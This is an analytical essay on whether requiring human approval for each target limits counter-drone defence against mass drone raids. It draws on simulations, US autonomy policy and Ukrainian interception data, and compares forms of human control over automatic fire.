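Researchers have started to train software to choose targets instead of writing the rules by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a simulation of 50 drones attacking three zones of different value, protected by four gun turrets. A program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. It received a penalty whenever a drone hit a zone, in proportion to the zone's value and the drone's explosive power. At each decision step, the program chose a target for every turret, working from noisy positions and often misjudging a drone's warhead.

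In 500 simulated attacks, the drones did 40.7% of the maximum possible damage against the trained program and 52.1% against a hand-written rule. The program also kept its turrets locked on a target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rule.

That is a real improvement, but the rule was a weak baseline. It ranked drones by their distance from the zones, the zones' value and size, and the drones' explosive power, but ignored the drones' speed and heading and the direction each turret was pointing. The trained program could infer speed and heading from earlier positions, and it had the turrets' angles. Some of its advantage may come from this extra information, and a more careful rule might narrow the gap. Even with the trained program, two fifths of the possible damage occurred because four turrets could not shoot fast enough.

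Palmas presents the program as an adviser to a human operator, who would approve or change its recommendations in real time, but his simulation has no operator. The drones start about 125 metres from the centres of the nearest zones, and a straight flight takes 4 to 13 seconds, so an operator who needed 20 seconds per approval would not have time to approve even one. The result shows how well software can choose targets when its choices take effect at once. Finding out how much its advice helps an operator would require an experiment with people.

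In another simulation, the defenders were drones too. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, set six of them to protect a cylindrical zone against ten attackers. Their software repeats the same steps at short intervals:

1. It estimates how likely the sensors are to detect each attacker and ignores those below a threshold.
2. It infers which attackers are probably communicating with each other, and how important each one is to the swarm.
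3. It combines this with how soon each attacker could reach the zone, to give each a priority.
4. It pairs defenders with attackers. There are 151,200 ways to give six defenders six different targets out of ten, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.
5. It lets defenders change targets, but not too often, because a defender that turns round wastes the distance it has already flown.

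The defenders intercepted 99.9% of the attackers over 5,000 simulated raids with perfect sensing, but 85.6% with uncertain sensing. The assignment software worked the same way in both cases, so nearly all the failures came from what the sensors missed. This fits the view of Karako and others that detection is the hard part of drone defence.

Pandey and Muniraj also derive an upper limit on how long the defence takes, measured in rounds of the steps above. If A attackers face D defenders and A is at least D, the expected number of rounds until the last attacker is gone is at most

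wait for first detection + (A − D) / (ΘD) + (1 + ln D) / Θ

Here Θ is, roughly, the lowest chance that a defender stops its assigned attacker in one round. If Θ is one half and detection is immediate, six defenders need at most about 7 rounds to stop ten attackers and about 20 to stop fifty. With twelve defenders, the limit for fifty attackers falls to about 13. Adding defenders does not shorten the wait for the first detection. The limit also does not show whether an attacker reaches the zone before the last round.

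Two assumptions make the results better than a real defence would achieve. The simulated defenders can fly up to 3.5 units per time step and the attackers only 0.5 to 1, whereas a Sting is less than twice as fast as a piston-engined Shahed. The defenders also survive each interception and go on to the next target, which is how six of them can stop ten attackers. Most of Ukraine's interceptors explode on impact, so six could stop at most six attackers.

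Software can also help before an attack by deciding where to station the defending drones. Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, treat this as a game in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker, knowing the plan, chooses the best response. Suppose one drone must guard two sites, worth 10 and 4, and always stops an attack on the site it guards. If it always guards the more valuable site, the attacker strikes the other and destroys 4. If it chooses at random each night, guarding the more valuable site with probability 5/7, the attacker can expect to destroy only about 2.9 at either site.

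Real cities have far more sites, and each attacker in this study can strike several times. The study's algorithm splits a city into neighbourhoods, solves a small game in each, and then distributes the defending drones among them. It did better than simpler methods in simulations on maps of 80 cities, though these assumed that a defender always destroys an attacker it meets. The computer works out the plan in advance, so it takes none of the crew's time during a raid.

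### Trials with real drones

In June 2024 the Pentagon's Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office tested companies' systems against attacks of up to 50 drones at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Its officials concluded that defeating such an attack required several kinds of weapon working together. The office doesn't appear to have published how many drones each system stopped or how long operators took to decide.

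If each approval takes 20 seconds, four operators could deal with 50 piston-engined Shaheds that arrive together and are detected 20 km away. Small quadcopters are slower but much harder to see. If a sensor detects them at 2 km and the crew has to act before they come within 500 metres, the crew has 90 seconds to respond to drones flying at 60 km/h. Four operators could approve 16 engagements in that time, so a group of 50 quadcopters would require thirteen operators. These distances are illustrative, but small drones at short range probably put more pressure on operators than Shaheds do.

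Companies have reported more impressive results from their own demonstrations. In the August 2025 test of the Leonidas microwave weapon, for example, the maker, Epirus, chose the conditions, and nobody had to pick out a friendly aircraft among the 49 quadcopters. The demonstration is good evidence that one microwave pulse can disable many small drones at short range, but it provides little evidence of how the weapon would perform in crowded airspace or against a Shahed.

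The US Marine Corps has begun training with the Marine Air Defense Integrated System, which carries radar, cameras, jammers, a 30 mm gun and Stinger missiles. Marines fired it at a drone during an exercise in the Philippines in April 2025, but a single target did not test how many drones the crew could handle. In March 2025 Anduril won a $200 million contract to give the system more autonomy and a small drone that hunts other drones, Defense One reported.

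Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which replaced the office that ran the Yuma trial, adopted standard testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The guidelines may make American trials easier to compare. In October JIATF-401 chose four laser and microwave systems, from AeroVironment, Epirus, Kord and Boeing, for a pilot programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*. Ukraine's automated interceptors have faced a harder test in combat.

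Britain has worked more on the sensors. Its defence ministry's SAPIENT programme produced a common message format that lets sensors from different companies report to one system, and the British Standards Institution has published it as BSI Flex 335. Software can compare the reports and point a camera in the right direction, so an operator doesn't have to watch several screens. NATO has tested the format at its counter-drone exercises. In India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology helped fund Pandey and Muniraj's research at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, but the published work is still a simulation.

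### What American policy permits

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive already lets the military use automatic fire against saturation attacks, within limits. Its categories fit the four forms of human authority fairly well.

| Form of authority | Category in the directive | Do senior officials have to approve the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Semi-autonomous | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
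| Group approval | Semi-autonomous, if the group is specific enough | No, on the same condition |
| Supervised automatic engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed sites, ships or vehicles |
| Standing authorisation with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment |

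The last exception mostly covers jammers, so a jammer could act against drones with neither a supervisor nor the senior review, while a gun could not.

The Department of Defense broadened the saturation clause of its directive in 2023. The earlier edition covered the static defence of crewed installations and weapons on board crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 edition adds networked defence, in which the weapon may stand some distance from the site it protects. A launcher several kilometres out can fire at approaching drones earlier. The 2023 edition also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as they select only equipment as targets. The drone-warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

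The clause still covers only "local" defence, and an installation must have people in it. A gun that protects an airbase clearly qualifies. A belt of interceptors across a whole region would be hard to describe as local, and an unstaffed electricity substation doesn't seem to qualify. An automatic defence for either would probably need the senior review.

Weapons that are exempt from this review still have to meet the directive's other requirements. Their makers must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Operators must also be able to switch the system's functions off and see its status, a kind of information the new watch on the Gettysburg lacked.

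The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update the directive has probably passed. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported what seems to be the same order on 8 June, which would put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Just Security had urged the Pentagon to clarify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. That clarification would affect any defence that relies on operators approving targets as a group.

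Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to get counter-drone weapons to the troops faster. His memorandum of 28 September 2026 tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It targets four causes of delay: permission to connect equipment to military networks, radio frequencies, weapons-safety reviews and legal reviews. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing to JIATF-401.

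The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these weapons, according to the department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Those rules include the law on protecting military sites in the United States from drones. A base may therefore receive an automatic gun sooner, but its commander needs the same authority as before to fire it.

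Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. The changes from the original were administrative, removing references to a deputy general counsel and sending completed legal reviews through JIATF-401's own legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A change more relevant to base commanders came in January, when updated guidance from the task force gave them more authority to act against drones at sites in the United States (Department of War, *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*).

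On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them to the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon is still setting it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, had set deadlines for the next steps. The command will probably influence which firing modes new weapons have, but widening the conditions under which an automatic mode is exempt from senior review would require a change to the directive.

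## Is human approval the step that fails when a defence is saturated?

American policy already permits automatic fire against saturation attacks, but a defence gains from it only if drones are getting through while people decide. The argument for dropping per-target approval has four premises:

1. In a mass attack, targets arrive faster than people can approve interceptions.
2. More people or better displays can't close the gap.
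3. This delay lets the targets through, rather than a lack of sensors or interceptors.
4. A machine would choose targets at least as well as people do.

The conclusion depends on all four. Without the third, instant approval does not increase the number of drones stopped. It may stop more drones without the fourth, but also bring down more friendly and civilian aircraft.

### The argument at its strongest

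According to QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose", mainly because jamming cuts the link between operators and their machines, and because machines that coordinate with each other can act faster than officers can pass on orders. Commanders would therefore set limits beforehand. A commander might, for example, allow strikes on armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person's confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital. People would still make the decisions about escalation.

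Most of the essay is about attacking, and only its argument about speed applies fully to air defence. The essay offers no interception data to support that argument. Jamming matters less because a missile battery's crew usually sits close enough to its launchers to stay connected. An interceptor drone can lose its link, but terminal homing solves that problem once a person has chosen the target.

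Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* applies the argument about speed to drone raids, on the grounds that an attacker can send more targets a minute than one person can engage. But the article is about the workload of pilots, who have to fly each interceptor to its target. It praises Ukraine's June system because one operator, who still selects each target, can run several interceptions at once. The article therefore supports automating the interceptor's flight, which takes far longer than approving the target.

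### What the sceptics say

The sceptics' best evidence comes from very small attacks. On 17 October 2023, militias backed by Iran sent two drones at the al-Asad airbase in Iraq. American troops shot one down and damaged the other, but it got through and injured several of them. The next day a drone hit the al-Tanf base in Syria after the defenders had stopped another. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a Center for a New American Security study, describes both attacks. A crew facing two drones hardly has a queue of approvals, although it may still hesitate.

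Pettyjohn and Campbell call detection "often the most difficult step". They write that defenders usually have minutes to make all their decisions, from locating a drone to checking whether they hit it. They also found that the United States lacks large reserves of affordable interceptors. Tom Karako of CSIS also puts sensors and weapon numbers first. He told Breaking Defense that the army already has a suitable weapon in the Coyote interceptor and should buy many more.

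Kateryna Bondar of CSIS attributes Ukraine's results to a combination of factors, including cheap interceptors, trained operators in specialised units, software that merges data from different sensors, and onboard AI. But she advises the American military to prioritise functions that make operators more efficient over autonomy for its own sake. Ukraine's Brave1 similarly says its own projects should ease the burden on operators without replacing them, according to Kyiv Post.

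None of these people opposes automation in general. Pettyjohn and Campbell want AI to speed up both identification and engagement, which a defence could do with or without a person approving each shot. They mainly dispute the argument's third premise, because they think other things fail before human approval does.

### What ran short in ten raids

How many targets a defence can engage depends on whichever part gives out first. If a group of drones arrives together, the number is at most the smallest of

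D, mT/τ and I/k

Here D is the number of drones detected in time, and mT/τ is the number of approvals that m operators can complete in the window. I is the number of suitable interceptors within reach, and k is how many the crew fires at each drone.

Suppose 100 drones arrive together and the radar detects 80 in time. The defence has 40 interceptors and fires two at each drone, so it can engage at most 20. Its three operators need 20 seconds for each approval. Against piston-engined drones they have time to approve 45 interceptions, so the number of interceptors is the limit. Against jet drones flying at 600 km/h they have time to approve only 12, so approval becomes the limit. But if only ten of the interceptors are fast enough to catch a jet drone, the defence can engage just five, and interceptors are the limit again.

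The table applies this test to the cases from the earlier sections. The last column is a judgement based on public accounts, which are thin for some cases.

| Raid | Time available | Who approved | What probably ran short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, May 2026, nearly 7,500 drones in a month | Minutes for each drone | Command posts, gun crews and pilots | Little, with about 95% stopped at the peak |
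| Ukraine, October 2026, jet-powered drones | Seconds for a gun crew, often minutes for its command post | The same people | Interceptors that can catch a jet |
| Moscow, 17 November 2026, 321 drones near the city | About six minutes over 15 km | Not published | Radar coverage at low altitude |
| Israel, April 2024, about 170 drones | Hours | Fighter crews, under rules set beforehand | Missiles on the first jets |
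| Nevatim airbase, October 2024, ballistic missiles | Minutes | Not published | Interceptors ready to fire |
| Gulf states, March 2026, drones and missiles | Up to ten minutes for a drone, about two for a ballistic missile | Not published | Detection of drones, and interceptors for missiles |
| USS Carney, October 2023, 19 targets in ten hours | Minutes for each drone | The captain and his watch officers | Nothing reported |
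| USS Gravely, January 2024, one cruise missile | Under a minute from eight miles out | The crew, perhaps by switching on an automatic gun | Unknown |
| Tsezar Kunikov, February 2024, about ten boats | 20 minutes, by an unverified Russian account | The ship's crew | Early sighting and effective guns |
| Russian air bases, June 2025, 117 quadcopters | Between 30 seconds and three minutes | Not published | Warning, and perhaps time to approve |

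**Premise 1** is true of only some raids. It is most plausible for quadcopters launched beside a runway and for several ballistic missiles aimed at one ship. It is false for the Carney, for the defence of Israel in April 2024 and probably for Moscow, where the drones came over many hours. Even if the 2,500 drones that Russia launched in one week of May all came during eight-hour nights, they averaged only one every 80 seconds across the whole of Ukraine.

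**Premise 2** is weakest on land, where a country can add crews and command posts to share the decisions. A warship has only one combat information centre, and a second officer can't do much about a missile that leaves 15 seconds to respond. Software can also reduce the work before a person sees it. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, Brian Shand of the American defence company L3Harris argues that manufacturers should concentrate on turning fragmented sensor data into something an operator can act on. His company has an interest in selling such products, but simple arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose a display shows 100 tracks, of which 40 are duplicates, birds or the defender's own drones. At 20 seconds each, one operator needs about 33 minutes to check them all. If software removes those 40 and a camera image halves the time for the rest, the operator needs ten minutes.

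However, this sorting is also a decision. If the software wrongly discards a real attacker as a duplicate, the drone flies on without any person having decided to let it through.

**Premise 3** has little support in the table. Slow approval is a plausible cause in one case, the Russian air bases, and can't be excluded for the Gravely. But for four of the ten raids, nobody has published who approved the shots, so slow approval might have played a part there.

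### Why did Ukraine stop fewer drones in summer 2026?

Ukraine is the hardest test for both sides of this debate. By May, interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to *A war of drones*. That month, Ukraine's defence faced more drones than in any previous month, people chose the targets, and the interception rate peaked at around 95%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mass attack makes human approval unworkable. However, the 95% overstates how many interceptions people approved, because Ukraine's counts usually include drones lost to jamming.

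The interception rate for jet-powered drones was only about 50% to 60% in the summer, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026). Those who think human approval is the step that fails can correctly point out that jets leave less time for a decision.

The number of drones launched can't show whether human approval was the limit, because speed also matters. In the formula mT/τ, a drone that flies three times as fast uses up three times as much of an operator's capacity. Kyle Glen told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's Air Force reported fewer than 6,000 launches in June and fewer than 5,000 in July. One might expect a defence limited by approval to do better against fewer drones, but July's 1,500 jets and roughly 3,500 other drones would have used about as much of the command posts' capacity as May's nearly 7,500 drones, or slightly more.

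The speed of the interceptors is a better explanation. However quickly someone approves the attack, a Sting can only meet a jet from the front or the side. A quick order helps there, but a faster interceptor helps more. In the earlier example, a crew 10 km to one side of a Geran-5's route needs a minute to launch. With a Sting, the crew must get the order 166 seconds before the two drones meet. With a 600 km/h interceptor, 120 seconds are enough. The faster interceptor saves 46 seconds, whereas removing a 20-second approval saves 20.

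The people involved also blame speed. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told the newspaper that interceptors against jets were still in development, and an engineer on one of the programmes called it "an engineering problem". *A war of drones* blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. Engineers who build interceptors have a reason to say that Ukraine needs better ones, and an air force has little reason to publicise slow decisions. Still, no public account from Ukraine seems to blame the approval step.

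Results from single raids weakly support the same conclusion. If approvals were the limit, the defence should stop a smaller share of the jets when more come at once. Ukraine's Air Force claimed to have stopped 146 jets, or 84%, in a daytime raid on 30 September, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), which implies that about 174 were launched. It claimed 56 of 70 (80%) on 26 October, according to UNN's *3 of 4 missiles launched by Russia and 80% of jet-powered drones* (2026). It claimed 56 of 74 (76%) on 3 November and 45 of 64 (70%) on 24 November, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones* (2026).

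The rate was highest in the largest raid and lowest in the smallest. But it also fell steadily from September to November, so worsening weather or new Russian tactics might explain the difference. Four raids is a small sample, two of them came by day, and the Air Force published some of the counts while drones were still in the air.

Slow approval could explain part of the gap between jets and slower drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that from 22 to 28 November Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets, or 23% of them, and roughly 70 other drones, or 9%. Whatever lets the slower drones through probably lets jets through as well, which leaves about 14 percentage points for everything that gets worse with speed. Late approval could account for only some of those points, because slow interceptors, missed shots and gunners having six seconds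 to aim would also contribute.

### The satellite outage of October 2026

From 14 to 24 October, Ukraine's crews had restricted access to Starshield, the American satellite service that many of them use to control interceptors. During the disruptions, the interception rate for jets fell from 77% to about 74%, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* (2026).

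The outage is the closest thing to an experiment, because one part of the defence got worse while Russia kept attacking. The institute says that interceptor drones largely need the service to reach the speeds required against jets. If so, a three-point drop is surprisingly small. Crews may have found other links, or fighter aircraft and missiles may have made most of the kills. The outage doesn't isolate the effect of human approval, because a poor connection can delay both orders and a pilot's steering.

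Three points are also less than the uncertainty in Ukraine's own numbers. For all of October, the General Staff reported that 75% of Shahed-type drones were shot down, while the Air Force's daily figures add up to 84% of all drones (5,169 of 6,158). Critical Threats couldn't fully explain the difference. The Air Force's count includes decoys, yet its total is lower than the General Staff's.

Some units reported stopping around 80% of jets by late October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). Critical Threats thinks the production of jet-powered interceptors may partly explain the improvement since summer. Nobody has reported that Ukraine stopped requiring people to choose targets, but Defence24 suspects that it reorganised its interceptor units, and that could also have made orders faster.

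### Would a machine choose as well?

The evidence for the fourth premise is thin. In Palmas's simulation, a trained program chose targets better than a hand-written rule, but he didn't compare it with a crew. The American planning experiments compared software with people, but on a different task. Neither tested whether software can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one in a crowded sky.

Lange (2026), who writes a newsletter on military technology and says he tests such systems, reports that most demonstrations of interceptor drones end with few or no targets destroyed. He blames sensors and control software that "fool themselves or simply glitch", and thinks this is why Ukraine still employs thousands of pilots. His post is informal, gives no numbers and advertises his own series of articles. It also concerns hitting targets rather than choosing them, but an automatic defence must do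 both, and one that often misses uses up interceptors faster than a good pilot would.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* predicts that software which merges sensor data and assigns targets will soon choose and strike them without an operator. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that the software will make fewer mistakes.

However, software only has to match the person who would be making the decision at four in the morning with 30 tracks on the screen, not a rested officer with plenty of time.

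### Replies to the sceptics

Approval can also fail without causing delay. The Cipher Brief describes safeguards that exist only in name once there are more targets than any operator can review. Two-second approvals keep up with a large raid, so the interception rate stays high. Ukraine's results in May are therefore good evidence that people can approve fast enough, but weak evidence that they examine what they approve. Careless approval also does less harm in Ukraine's closed airspace than it would elsewhere.

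Another reply is that a country can't keep adding trained crews. Bondar's advice requires a training programme and specialised units, and Karako wants counter-drone skills to spread far beyond the army's air defence specialists. Ukraine's Air Force already finds people harder to get than interceptors. But the shortage is mostly of pilots, and automating the pursuit of drones would free many of them to approve targets.

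Future drones may also coordinate with each other. The sceptics rely on slow drones that arrive separately, but a swarm could arrive together. Joey Gagnard, a former senior warrant officer in the US Army, told The Cipher Brief that swarms were "an absolute game-changer for any campaign". Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan and expect China to mix drones and missiles in large salvos and to send autonomous swarms. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* quotes them as saying that American forces would probably struggle against such attacks without microwave weapons and AI. Because microwaves mainly save interceptors and AI mainly saves time, their forecast supports faster decisions but does not show that human approval would fail before the ammunition ran out.

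Some data support the reply about concentration. An attacker doesn't have to saturate a whole country, and crews 300 km away can't help a city under attack. Monitoring channels reported more than 630 Russian drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026). The average path inside the city limits grew from 17 to 30.5 km.

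These figures aren't evidence of slow approval, though. Even a jet at 600 km/h takes three minutes to fly 30 km, long enough for one officer to approve nine interceptions, and the average was about eight drones a day. The drones will have come in bunches, and crews may hold fire over houses, but the defenders more likely lacked weapons that could reach the drones.

If 100 jets instead reached one city within the same 90 seconds, the defence would need 25 officers, each with time for four approvals, and 200 fast interceptors within reach if it fired two at each jet. At present Ukraine would run out of interceptors first. As it buys more, I/k rises while mT/τ stays the same, and approval could become the limit it is already claimed to be.

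### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The armed forces could answer much of this from their own logs. For every drone that got through, they would need the time of the first detection, the time when the operator saw the track, the time of the approval, and the times of the launch and the result. Each failure would then fall into one of four groups:

- The sensors detected the drone too late or never.
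- No suitable interceptor was ready within reach.
- The drone was still waiting for a decision when the engagement window closed.
- The crew fired and missed.

Instant approval can help only with drones in the third group. Suppose, as a guess, that a fifth of the 255 jets that got through in late November belonged to it. If the defenders had immediately approved firing on all 51 and stopped 60% of them, they would have brought down about 31 more, raising the interception rate from 77% to 80%. If the share were four fifths, the rate would have risen to about 88%, and the case for removing approval would be much stronger.

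The logs would also show whether the third group grows with the number of tracks on the screen. If it does, human approval limits the defence, and larger raids will make the problem worse. If the group consists mostly of single drones that looked like friendly aircraft, the delay comes from uncertain identification, and a machine with the same sensors would have the same difficulty identifying them.

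Logs of past raids can't show what would have happened without human approval. To test that, an armed force could replay recorded raids to crews in a simulator, once with per-target approval and once with automatic fire that the crew can stop. Both versions would need the same detections and the same number of interceptors, and would have to include friendly and civilian aircraft. Otherwise automatic fire might do better just by shooting at everything.

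## Which kinds of human control could keep up with a mass attack?

If approving each drone takes too long, an officer could still keep some control by deciding about several drones at once, deciding before the raid, or deciding only about tracks that look doubtful. Suppose 40 tracks approach a city together. Software classifies them all as drones, but one is a friendly helicopter. The table shows how long each arrangement would keep one officer busy, using illustrative times per decision.

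| Arrangement | Decisions during the raid | Officer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | 40 at 20 s each | 800 s |
| Group approval | 5 groups of eight at 30 s each | 150 s |
| Approval of doubtful tracks only | 6 at 40 s each | 240 s |
| Supervised automatic engagement | None required, 20 s for each track he chooses to check | As much as he has |
| Standing authorisation | None | 0 s |

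Over the 15 km stretch used earlier, one officer would have 300 seconds to deal with piston-engined drones and 90 seconds to deal with jets flying at 600 km/h. If he approved targets one by one, he would reach only 15 of the slow drones. In the same 300 seconds, he could decide on all five groups or all six doubtful tracks. Against the jets, the groups would take two officers and the doubtful tracks three.

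### Approving drones in groups

Under group approval, the officer sees a cluster on the map with its heading, speed and height, and perhaps camera images of some of the drones in it. If he has thirty seconds to check eight tracks, he has less than four seconds for each. If he approves the cluster that includes the helicopter, he also approves an attack on the helicopter.

Suppose the operator would spot nine in ten such mistakes if he had 20 seconds for the track, but only half if he had four. The shorter time would then raise the chance that he approves the attack on the helicopter from 10% to 50%. Nobody seems to have measured either rate. But if he approved targets one at a time, he would leave 25 of the 40 tracks undecided, so per-target approval isn't clearly safer for the people on the ground.

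Software can make the groups safer by including only tracks that match in speed, height and origin. This would keep out a fighter jet, but perhaps not a helicopter hunting the drones, which may fly almost as low and slowly as they do. The officer could also approve a fixed list of tracks instead of an area. Any new track would then need a new approval, and if two tracks merged on the radar, both would drop off the list. An attacker could make drones cross paths to force the officer to approve them again.

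Doroftei and colleagues recommend displays that save the operator's attention by automatically clustering low-priority tracks when the screen gets crowded. A cluster that is safe to ignore for a minute may not be safe to shoot at as a whole, so a defence would need stricter rules for grouping targets than for grouping tracks on a display.

### Permission given before the raid

A commander who gives a standing authorisation knows the flight plans, the weather and the drones the enemy usually sends, but does not yet have radar tracks of the incoming targets. For such cases, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Air defence can add limits on the target's speed and height, which radar already measures.

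The time limit matters because friendly aircraft turn up unexpectedly. If they enter a sector r times an hour on average, the chance that at least one does so within t hours is

1 − e^(−rt)

If one such aircraft appears every 20 hours on average, the chance of at least one appearing is 33% over an eight-hour night but 5% over a single hour. A commander can greatly reduce the danger by switching the permission on only when a raid approaches. The system would fire at the aircraft only if it also met the other conditions.

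Those conditions are hard to set. Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air defence systems, point out in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that a system will miss real targets if its description of them is too precise. A speed range of 150 to 220 km/h covers the piston-engined Shahed and excludes most airliners, which approach a runway at roughly 250 km/h, but it also excludes every jet-powered Shahed. If the commander raises the upper limit to 600 km/h, the range includes airliners that are taking off and landing, and the commander has to rely on the limits on area and height to protect them or close the airport.

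A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a fault. With a cap of ten, a system that had mistaken friendly aircraft for drones would stop after ten launches. But in a raid of 40 drones it would stop three times until a person authorised more launches, which amounts to group approval of drones that nobody has looked at.

A standing authorisation usually fails because the situation changes and nobody cancels it. For example, a helicopter crew may divert into the sector, or an airfield may reopen early. Somebody therefore has to watch for such changes and be able to withdraw the authorisation, even if they never look at any drones.

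### Automatic fire with a veto

A supervisor with a veto sees the same tracks as an officer who approves each shot, and needs just as long to check one. If the supervisor runs out of time, the system fires, whereas a system that needs the officer's approval holds fire and the drone flies on.

The supervisor can check 15 of the 40 slow tracks in 300 seconds. If he picks them at random, he has a 38% chance of checking the helicopter. Against the jets he can check only four, which lowers his chance to 10%.

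Many short-range systems need only about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, according to Bode and Watts. A designer could make the system show each planned shot on screen for 30 seconds before launch. In that time, piston-engined drones would cover 1.5 km of the 15 km stretch, which is acceptable, but the fastest jets would cover 5 km. If the supervisor instead pauses the whole system for 20 seconds to check one track, the other jets come more than 3 km closer.

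Some defences must fire too quickly for a human veto to be useful. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that human control is sometimes impossible or an illusion, and that a person in the loop can make a system work less well, as with a ship's self-defence system in automatic mode. The missile that came within a mile of USS Gravely left no time for a useful veto, but a Shahed that radar has followed for five minutes does leave time for one.

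### Approving only the doubtful tracks

Under exception-only approval, the system fires by itself at clearly hostile tracks and holds fire on doubtful ones until a person decides. A track might count as doubtful because the sensors give conflicting readings or because it came from an unusual direction.

The officer can then spend longer on each decision, provided he doesn't have to search for information. Doroftei and colleagues suggest putting the latest camera image, a short history of the track and any radio identification in one place. They also want markers that fade as the data gets older, and a record of why an operator dismissed an alert.

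The greatest danger is a wrong classification made with high confidence. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, its computer had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. If that classification had carried high confidence, an exception-only system would have fired without an operator's approval. The test for when to involve an operator therefore has to use something other than the classification itself, such as flight plans or a second sensor.

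An attacker could also create doubt deliberately, for instance with decoys that fly like light aircraft. If 20 of the 40 tracks were doubtful, the officer would need 800 seconds, as long as it would take to approve every drone individually. The commander would have to decide in advance what the system does with doubtful tracks that nobody reaches in time.

### An approval that expires

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a computer simulation in which two drones and a ground vehicle protect a stretch of coast. An approval applies to a single threat and lapses after 15 seconds. An interception goes through these steps:

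1. Radar and a radio receiver both report an intruder within three seconds of each other.
2. A camera confirms it, also within three seconds. The confirmation lasts ten seconds unless the camera renews it.
3. A supervisor authorises action against that particular intruder.
4. The software sends the nearest drone to intercept it, and the ground vehicle to observe.

The interceptor set off in all 20 runs when the supervisor decided immediately or after five or ten seconds, but never when he took 20 seconds. The camera had the intruder in view for only about 8.5 seconds, so the last confirmation expired about 18.5 seconds after the first, before the 20-second approval came.

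The expiry time prevents an old decision from launching a weapon after the situation has changed. In 15 seconds a piston-engined Shahed flies 750 metres and a fast jet 2.5 km, whereas a standing authorisation may be hours old. The drawback is that a slow decision lets the drone through. An officer who needs 20 seconds would have been too late even for this single intruder, and in a mass attack most drones would have to wait longer for a decision. Borghoff and colleagues therefore recommend basing the expiry time on how long people need to decide. A camera that kept following the drone would also help by continually renewing the confirmation.

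The simulation also revealed several weaknesses:

- The approval could trigger more than one launch while it was valid. In an early version, the software kept switching between the two interceptors, and both flew at the same intruder and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once.
- When they fed in false sensor data, the software confirmed an intruder that didn't exist in all ten runs. Only the supervisor's refusal prevented a launch, but the supervisor was a script that they had set to refuse. A real officer would have seen the same false evidence.
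- A forged order sent straight to the dispatching software bypassed the approval altogether.
- An intruder that came from behind never crossed the camera's view, so the system never asked for a decision about it.

The simulation shows that software can enforce an expiring approval. It involved no people and only one intruder at a time, so it does not show how a crew would cope with forty such approvals.

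### Is approval already a formality?

Bode and Watts argue that people who operate air defences often approve shots without any real chance to judge them. In their account, automation has turned operators from active controllers into monitors, who have too little to do most of the time and too much in an emergency. They want crews to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know the situation around them, and be able to question what the computer proposes.

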